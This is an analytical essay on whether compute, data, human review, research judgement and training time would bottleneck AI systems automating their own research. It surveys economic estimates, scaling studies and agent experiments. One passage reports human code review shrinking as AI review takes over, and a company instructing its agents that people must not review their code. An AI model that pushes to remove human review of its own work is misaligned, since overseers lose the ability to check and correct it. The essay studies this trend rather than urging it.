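A simplified example shows how the same company records can support both answers. Suppose that over several years wages stay the same and compute becomes ten times cheaper. The company hires ten times as many people, and both its research compute and its largest training run grow 1,000-fold.

An analyst who treats compute as the input sees that its price relative to labour fell to a tenth and that the company responded by using 100 times as much per employee. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2, and the inputs look like substitutes.

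Another analyst treats frontier experiments as the input. Each experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, and each unit of compute costs a tenth as much, so an experiment costs 100 times as much. The company can run as many experiments as before but has ten times as many employees. The hundredfold rise in price therefore reduced experiments per employee only tenfold. Since 10 is the square root of 100, σ is ½ and the inputs look like complements.

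Both analysts have done the arithmetic correctly. They disagree about how large an experiment has to be, which the company's accounts don't show.

Whitfill and Wu also lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in their data. They warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

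The fixed ratio also weakens one argument for the second version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ, yet it changes σ dramatically. But if K is always a third of T, then ln(K/H) equals ln T − ln H − ln 3. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation and will explain most of the variation, whatever companies need for their research. So although the second version explains 98 per cent of the variation, this is weak evidence that it is correct.

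A ratio that changed over time would bias both estimates, but an error that was the same everywhere would not, because the constant would absorb it. The ratio is uncertain even for OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate that 90 per cent of its research and development compute went to experiments implies nine units of experiment compute for each unit of final training compute. The two figures differ by a factor of 27, though they may define research differently.

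More observations of the same kind might not help much. Between 2014 and 2024, chips became cheaper, training runs grew and companies hired more people, all together. Growing enthusiasm for AI could raise both wages and compute per employee without one causing the other. To reduce this problem, Whitfill and Wu used only the differences in AI companies' wages that followed from local wage levels. The estimates, 2.77 and 0.13, still disagreed. The method also assumes that companies could rent as many chips as they wanted at the listed price, which is doubtful during a shortage.

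*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues including Whitfill and Wu, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. It says it is still unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute.

### The case that researchers can get by with less

Tom Davidson argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, that compute probably won't stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages. He was responding to writers at Epoch AI who had used an estimate from American manufacturing of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. With equal weights on the two inputs, that figure would cap AI progress at five or six times its present pace, however many AI researchers a company could run. Other economic estimates of this elasticity give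 caps between 2 and about 100 times the present pace.

Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these estimates to AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers but not better ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company's progress would be if all its researchers were as good as its best one, rather than average. The median answer was six times faster.

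Economists also tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise production around a newly plentiful input. Davidson thinks AI researchers working at high speed could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Any savings from better-designed experiments would add to this gain.

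In Whitfill and Wu's equation, the speed of algorithmic progress is θA^φF^λ, where A is algorithmic efficiency and F is research effort. If doubling A doubles both the AI labour and the number of experiments, then F doubles too, whatever the value of σ. The speed of progress is then proportional to A^(φ+λ), and progress accelerates if φ + λ is above 1, which is the same as r being above 1. The cap disappears because neither input stays fixed. This assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment by as much as they reduce the compute needed to run an AI researcher, and the two could well fall at different rates.

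The argument fails, however, if a useful experiment must use a fixed share of the compute in the largest training run. Better algorithms would make the small trial model more capable, but they would also improve the frontier model it represents, so the laboratory could run no more experiments of the required size than before.

Davidson replies in the same Forethought note that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments at ever smaller fractions of frontier scale. He also points out that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

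Davidson lists his arguments in roughly ascending order of importance. The last is that a company needs only one route to better AI that isn't limited by compute. If large experiments became the obstacle, researchers could, for example, work on the software that lets models use tools or have models generate data to train their successors.

Davidson's best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1, largely because he finds a cap below ten times the present pace implausible. He bases that judgement on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what abundant labour could do, not on measurement. Forecasts within this range diverge sooner than he believes, which is after labour has grown about 100,000-fold. With 10,000 times the labour, roughly the step from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, the formula with equal weights gives a hundredfold speed-up if σ is 1 and a fifteenfold speed-up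 if it is 0.83. Either would transform the field, but the fifteenfold speed-up is already about half the 32-fold cap for that value of σ.

He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent despite compute bottlenecks. He used the term to mean a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year without more hardware.

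### Gains that appear only at scale

The opposing case rests on the observation that an algorithm's value can depend on how much compute a developer uses with it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time in small models and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements partly overlapped, and together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9.

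Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that matter more at larger scales. The bigger one was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the 2017 design that modern language models use. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

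The other change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing data more slowly than model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the two should grow in equal proportion, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling.

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the total gain for a model at the scale of 2023. They could account for a factor of 3,360. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the better balance of data and model size a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Developers who worked only with small models would have seen far slower progress. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the rates as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

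The factor of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Gundlach and colleagues also don't know which recipe each developer followed before 2022, and they studied only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

These results bear more directly on training compute than on experiment compute. A laboratory may need a huge training run to get the full benefit of a new design, yet be able to discover the design with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues used tiny models to detect the Transformer's growing advantage. If their extrapolation is right, it is an example of what Davidson expects AI researchers to do. Most of the lesser improvements had about the same value at every size tested, so small experiments would have been enough to find those too.

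Kaplan and colleagues' recipe is an example of the opposite. Later researchers traced its error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan and colleagues had studied. The two recipes perform about equally well in the range they tested and diverge above it, so more experiments of the same size could hardly have exposed the mistake. But its effect was modest, a factor of about 3.7 in training compute by 2023.

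Gundlach and colleagues' findings also weaken Davidson's argument from history. He infers from steady algorithmic progress that research stayed productive while frontier experiments became scarcer. But if an algorithm saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, measured efficiency can keep rising as runs grow, without any new discovery. The compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth may explain the steady trend better than a regular supply of new ideas does. A long compute shortage would then slow measured progress even if researchers remained just as inventive.

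Davidson's side could reply that, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, researchers might find algorithms better suited to small runs if compute stopped growing. Nobody has yet seen a leading laboratory do this, because none has had to work with fixed compute for long.

### Returns to research when compute stays fixed

Even if nothing caps research effort, progress slows if the returns to that effort, r, are too low. Here r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles, so r is 2 if efficiency quadruples. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

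Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They compared growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, their measure of research effort. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90 per cent credible interval was 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two areas, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include 1.

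Papers are a poor measure of effort because ideas spread between fields. Language models, for instance, use a type of connection between layers that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in the field roughly tripled each year. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, in line with its estimated share of research spending, these figures give an r slightly below 1.

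Both methods measure the returns to research effort as a whole, which in the past included rapidly growing compute. If automation multiplies only labour, research effort grows more slowly. With σ at 1 and compute accounting for two thirds of research spending, a 1 per cent increase in labour raises research effort by a third of 1 per cent. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1, although the top of the interval for language models would still be just above 1.

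This contradicts Davidson, who thinks the returns are "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if σ is 1. Under Ho and Whitfill's assumptions, fixed compute can make progress fade even without capping research effort. Davidson could again answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Labour and the number of experiments would then grow together, and there would be no reason to divide by three.

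The adjustment can change a forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results and ignore possible shortages of compute and data. They assume that algorithmic efficiency takes 4.5 months to double at first and that the AI workforce grows in proportion to that efficiency. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so after nine doublings progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If compute stays fixed and Ho and Whitfill's adjustment applies, each doubling instead takes about 46 per cent longer than the one before.

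| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | No compute bottleneck | Compute fixed, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 6.6 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 7.6 years |
| All nine together | 17 months | 23 years |

The first doubling, the only part of either path that resembles present experience, is the same in both columns.

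Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that, on the limited data available, an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They don't know whether experiments need to grow that much. Low-compute experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models and might learn to do it better.

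They also list reasons why the estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. Growing compute may have produced some of the gains that these estimates attribute to research, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, so r would be lower if compute were fixed. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training. The estimates also count researchers without accounting for their ability, although one brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not.

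### Does compute bind yet?

Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people. They take r, the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research inputs, as about 1, because both have grown roughly threefold a year. In Epoch AI's data, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency appears to raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. On these figures, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

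For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the productivity gain works out at about 9 per cent per point. The researchers consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. They also think the gain per point is rising.

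The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in inputs, that would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, less than the gain implied by the survey. A shortage of experiment compute would raise the threshold, because each improvement in AI researchers would add less to research effort than the last.

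A small test of AI agents suggests that compute is not always the first constraint. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Since people could still find improvements to the same small model, the agents seem to have been limited by a lack of good ideas rather than by the cost of experiments. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and a project this small can't show what frontier research requires.

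OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI found AI labour increasingly worth using compute on, even though chips used for it can't run experiments at the same time. Whitfill and Wu's data, which ends in 2024, shows no comparable shift.

Nearly all of these calculations hold compute fixed to isolate the effect of software, but the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. If σ is below 1, a laboratory's cap on research effort would double at the same pace, as long as its share of capacity stayed the same.

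Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) studied this wider system in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues build on the same framework. In their version, the slower loop through revenue adds to the loop through research, so the two together could sustain acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone.

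Software improvements can take effect almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A forecast for the first few months after full automation can therefore treat compute as nearly fixed, apart from chips that companies have already ordered. Over a decade, a shortage of compute might ease considerably, as long as investors keep paying for new factories and data centres.

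## Do data, human work and waiting time cap AI research?

A company with all the chips it could use would still need data to train its models, people to decide what to try and whether to believe the results, and time to run experiments, some of which take months however many researchers it has. Any of these needs could hold AI research back for a long time, though researchers have found at least a partial way around each one.

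### Running out of text

Language models first learn to predict text, most of it from the internet. Chan and colleagues argue that, on present trends, new internet data will arrive too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress. They cite a 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues, who expected developers to be training on roughly all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

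Developers will run out of text soon because their training datasets grow much faster than the stock of text. Suppose a developer uses a tenth of all suitable text today, its datasets triple every year, and the stock grows by 10 per cent a year. The developer would run out in a little over two years. If the stock were twice as large as estimated, it would run out only about eight months later.

Developers can pay experts to write worked answers, but people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. If nothing could replace human text, progress would slow once the text ran out.

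Learning more from the same text can help relieve the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as adding data. If a new method learns as much from one trillion words as the old one learned from two trillion, the usable supply has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues also cite researchers who think a lack of good data could hold capabilities back, and they leave the dispute open.

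Developers can also depend less on human text. In mathematics and programming, they can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The attempts become the training data, so nobody has to write out the solutions, but the developer still needs a supply of problems and a reliable way to mark the attempts. Chan and colleagues report that recent progress in both fields has relied on this method and on synthetic data, which is training material that models generate.

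Models have improved very quickly at tasks of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These gains depend heavily on how slow the starting code was, so they are useful for comparing models but a poor guide to the speed of real training runs.

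Checking is much harder in some other fields. Suppose a model needs a million marked attempts to learn a skill, and the developer can mark 1,000 at a time. If each attempt takes ten seconds to mark, as a short program might, the whole set takes less than three hours. If each attempt needs a week-long laboratory experiment, the set takes about 19 years. Chan and colleagues give biology as an example of a field where advances may have to rely on slower, noisier or costlier feedback. A developer could use a simulation or another AI model to mark the attempts, but the model in training would also learn the marker's mistakes.

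A shortage of human text can therefore limit progress in one field and hardly matter in another. AI research seems less exposed to it, because an agent can often change some code, run it and soon see whether a small model trains better. But there is no similarly quick way to check whether a research question was worth asking, and companies still rely mainly on people to judge that.

### The work that remains

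Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work instantly. Twenty days remain, so the project finishes five times sooner. If a share s of the work becomes instantaneous, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − s)

This is Amdahl's law, which also limits the gain from extra processor cores. If AI does its share s of the work k times faster instead of instantly, the speed-up falls to 1 / (1 − s + s/k).

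| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if that share takes no time | Speed-up if AI does it ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80 per cent | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 5.3 |
| 95 per cent | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 9.2 |

In the example, as long as people have to do the last 20 days of work, the speed-up is limited to five. If AI later learns to do 15 of those days' work instantly too, s rises from 80 to 95 per cent and the speed-up from 5 to 20. Automating 15 days of work at the beginning would have made the project only 1.18 times as fast. The work that limits the project at 80 per cent is also where the next large gain would come from, and success with the first 80 per cent doesn't show whether AI can learn to do the rest.

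The formula is easy to misuse, because s is a share of the time the work used to take. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, but this doesn't imply a fivefold speed-up, since engineers also spend time on work other than writing code. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

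By the formula, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would mean that three quarters of their work now took no time. Anthropic also measures the share of research and development that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If that 26 per cent took no time and AI gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

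### Weak links

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. If production consists of many tasks that are complements, the weakest tasks limit total output. Software, for example, accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. If it became free and instantaneous and nothing else changed, the formula gives 1/0.98, so the economy would be only about 2 per cent larger.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used a model of this kind to study American growth. They estimate that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. In their account, automation helps mainly by giving a growing share of tasks to machines, which keep improving quickly. According to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for about half of past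 growth.

They nevertheless expect AI's effects to come slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.* projects output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

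That reply objects that the model has a single stock of ideas raising productivity across all tasks, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to direct research at whichever tasks are holding them back. Rosenberg's bicycle makers did this when they replaced their slow drills. The model also treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within each task. If AI instead makes people faster at the tasks they keep, it can strengthen a weak link without replacing anyone. The reply admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building them into a model.

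An incentive to work on a bottleneck doesn't guarantee success. Carbon capture, for example, is still expensive. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how strongly they will constrain progress.

Other critics accept the idea of weak links but expect them to disappear sooner. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, yearly economic growth rises to 13 per cent by 2040. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 per cent by then, because its author expects earlier automation. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary.

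Their forecasts also cover the whole economy, where many tasks involve physical work. AI research happens mostly on computers, and its results are often easy to measure, so it may have fewer weak links. It could therefore become much faster while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Code review is already a bottleneck at software companies. A colleague normally reads and approves each change to a program's code before it takes effect, and AI can now write changes faster than people can read them.

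*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed. The study used records of 196,212 proposed changes and of when each developer used AI. It compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

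The company reached its goal after ten months. Proposed changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to AI itself. A developer's output rose by roughly 12 per cent when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

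Across the company, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives approximate numbers for every 100 changes at the start:

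| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. This is what we would expect if careful human attention had become the bottleneck. The company kept going by handling most of the extra work without it.

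Whether that removed the constraint or only hid its effects depends on how good the automated reviews are. He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss defects that surface later and code that becomes harder to maintain. Other companies may gain less, because this one gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

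*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a similar debate among developers. Some see human review as the obstacle to the gains expected from AI, and the software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code. Others want people to stay accountable at every step.

Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the test shows that automated review adds something to human review, but not what it would miss if people stopped reviewing.

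### Knowing what is worth doing

Research also requires judgement about which problem to choose, which result to trust and when to give up. AI agents can do well without much of this judgement if someone else has chosen the problem and defined success. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

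*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on research tasks with no fixed score. The research questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

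They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But they dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak tests. In one project the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

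Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. Before the main experiments, they had asked colleagues for predictions. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. Most also expected the agents to fail for lack of creativity and judgement, and the graders' reviews supported that prediction.

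Two papers are very little evidence. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team is most unsure about whether AI companies need this kind of research. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents that can't write a good paper could still speed it up enormously.

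Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also describes two possibilities for research judgement. Judgement may be a capability that more compute and data can't produce, in which case further progress would need a new idea, such as a successor to the Transformer. Or it may be something that AI systems are bad at for a while and then learn, as they learned to explain jokes.

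To measure whether models' judgement is improving, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed several models the work up to each point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step. The best model of November 2025 suggested the better step 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time.

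Anthropic had picked moments when people had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the human choice was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent still suggests improvement, but with so few cases each figure could be off by about 8 points by chance. Choosing the next step in someone else's project is also easier than seeing that the whole project should start again, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to do.

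Developers could try to improve models' judgement by training them on it, as they do with mathematics. This would require a way to tell good research from bad. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' main experiments mostly rejected the agents' drafts, but this is only weak evidence that they could do the job, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done almost as well.

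People still often intervene in the work of AI agents. According to the trade site Help Net Security, OpenAI's figures from September 2026 showed that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. How much this slows research depends on how long each intervention takes and how long the agent waits for it. A one-minute correction adds little time to an eight-hour task, unless the agent has to wait until the next morning for it. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

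### Waiting for results

Some delays would remain even if AI did all the work. Chan and colleagues say the most important is probably the time taken by large training runs, which can be three months or more. They know of no direct evidence on how much such delays will limit progress.

Suppose each new generation of models takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI made the research instantaneous, a new generation would arrive every three months instead of every twelve. This fourfold speedup is the maximum given by the partial-automation formula with s at 75 per cent. But each generation might improve on the last by more than before, so overall progress could speed up more than fourfold.

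Chan and colleagues ignored waiting time when they calculated the accelerating path. On that path, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency from the third onwards would take less time than one three-month training run. Companies would discover better algorithms faster than they could train large models with them, unless they shortened the runs or found another way to use the discoveries.

A company can keep improving an existing model after its initial training, which takes much less time than starting again, or use better algorithms to shorten the training run. If an improvement halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, a 90-day run takes 45 days on the same chips. But the company then gets the same capability sooner, rather than a better model after the full 90 days.

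A company could also start a new run every month, before the previous one has finished. New models would then arrive monthly, but each would reflect what researchers knew three months earlier, and the runs would have to share the available chips. Using more chips on a single run speeds it up only to a point, because each step of training builds on the result of the one before. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

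Research has a similar problem when steps depend on each other. If a project needs ten day-long experiments and each depends on the result of the one before, even a million researchers can't finish it in less than ten days.

The formula θA^φF^λ for the speed of progress, where F is research effort, doesn't include such a minimum. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort makes progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times the effort makes it a hundred times as fast. Much of the effort is wasted, but the speed has no upper bound. Citing Phil Trammell's July 2026 paper *The bounded parallelizability of R&D*, Chan and colleagues warn that models like this may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour. Historical tests of these models cover growth of a few per cent a year. The models also imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in a finite time. Chan and colleagues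 consider this impossible, because people or machines must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

A laboratory can sometimes avoid waiting by running experiments it may not need. Suppose a design involves three choices, each with ten options. Testing the options for one choice, keeping the best and moving on to the next takes 30 experiments in three rounds. The laboratory could instead test every combination in one round, but that takes 1,000 experiments, and each further choice multiplies that number by ten. Researchers with better judgement could run fewer experiments. If they could rule out eight of the ten options for each choice in advance, they would need only eight experiments to test all the remaining combinations.

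### Where the constraint goes next

When a company relieves one constraint, output rises only until the next one limits it. Anthropic says that employees working with AI now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. It describes the same shift in computer security, where Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and repairing them is now the slow part of the work.

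In the partial-automation formula, speeding up one part of the work always saves some time, because the same people can move on to the rest. A research organisation with separate stages may gain nothing. Suppose that every project has to pass through coding, review, experiments and interpretation, and that each stage can handle a certain number of projects a week:

| | Coding | Review | Experiments | Interpretation | Projects finished |
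|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Coding becomes ten times faster | 400 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Coding doubles again | 800 | 60 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Review becomes ten times faster | 800 | 600 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Interpretation becomes ten times faster | 800 | 600 | 100 | 800 | 100 |

The tenfold gain in coding raises the number of finished projects by only half, and the next doubling adds nothing because review is holding projects back. Someone who measured only finished projects might conclude from the third row that AI had stopped helping with research, while measuring only code would show an enormous acceleration. Faster review then lets researchers use some of the spare coding capacity.

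By the last row, three of the four stages are at least ten times as fast as at the start, and the organisation finishes two and a half times as many projects. Compute for experiments now limits the number of projects. The figure of 100 may be too high, because AI coding and review use some of the same chips.

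## What could tell a permanent limit from a removable one in advance?

The research organisation that finishes 100 projects a week could test whether compute is its bottleneck by adding chips and counting the finished projects again. If the number rose, compute had been limiting its output. This test can reveal more than years of records because it changes only one input. On its own, it can't show whether the limit is permanent, because that also depends on whether the organisation can keep buying chips or learn to need fewer.

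### Changing one input on purpose

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data on AI progress, so they propose experiments. In one, a laboratory would give its researchers random compute budgets and compare how much each improved the software. Without randomization, the most promising researchers would probably get the most compute, and nobody could separate the effect of the compute from that of the researchers.

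Cunningham and colleagues would vary the amount of labour as well, to measure how easily it replaces compute. The formula for research effort shows how large such an experiment would have to be. If labour and compute start out equal and have equal weights, effort rises by these amounts:

| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 33% | 41% | 46% |
| Ten times the labour | 82% | 216% | 333% |
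| Twice the labour and twice the compute | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When labour doubles, the first and last columns differ by only 13 percentage points, and research teams differ by more than that for many other reasons. A tenfold increase would separate the columns clearly, but few companies would give a team ten times the staff for an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of the extra people. They also suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would show what managers feel short of today, but estimating σ from them would require managers to distinguish a gain of 33 per cent from one of 41 per cent.

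Some of the tools for experiments on AI agents already exist. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that charges an agent for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops its work when the money runs out. Experimenters can change only the budget and see how the results respond. If results keep improving as the budget grows, resources are limiting the agent, but if results soon level off, the agent probably lacks good ideas.

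*TasteVal* (2026) fixes the amount of compute to measure judgement. An AI researcher chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. The project can last 120 hours but can use a single graphics processor for only 40 of them, so the researcher has to choose experiments carefully. If some researchers achieve far more than others with the same 40 hours, better judgement can make up for some missing compute, at least in small projects.

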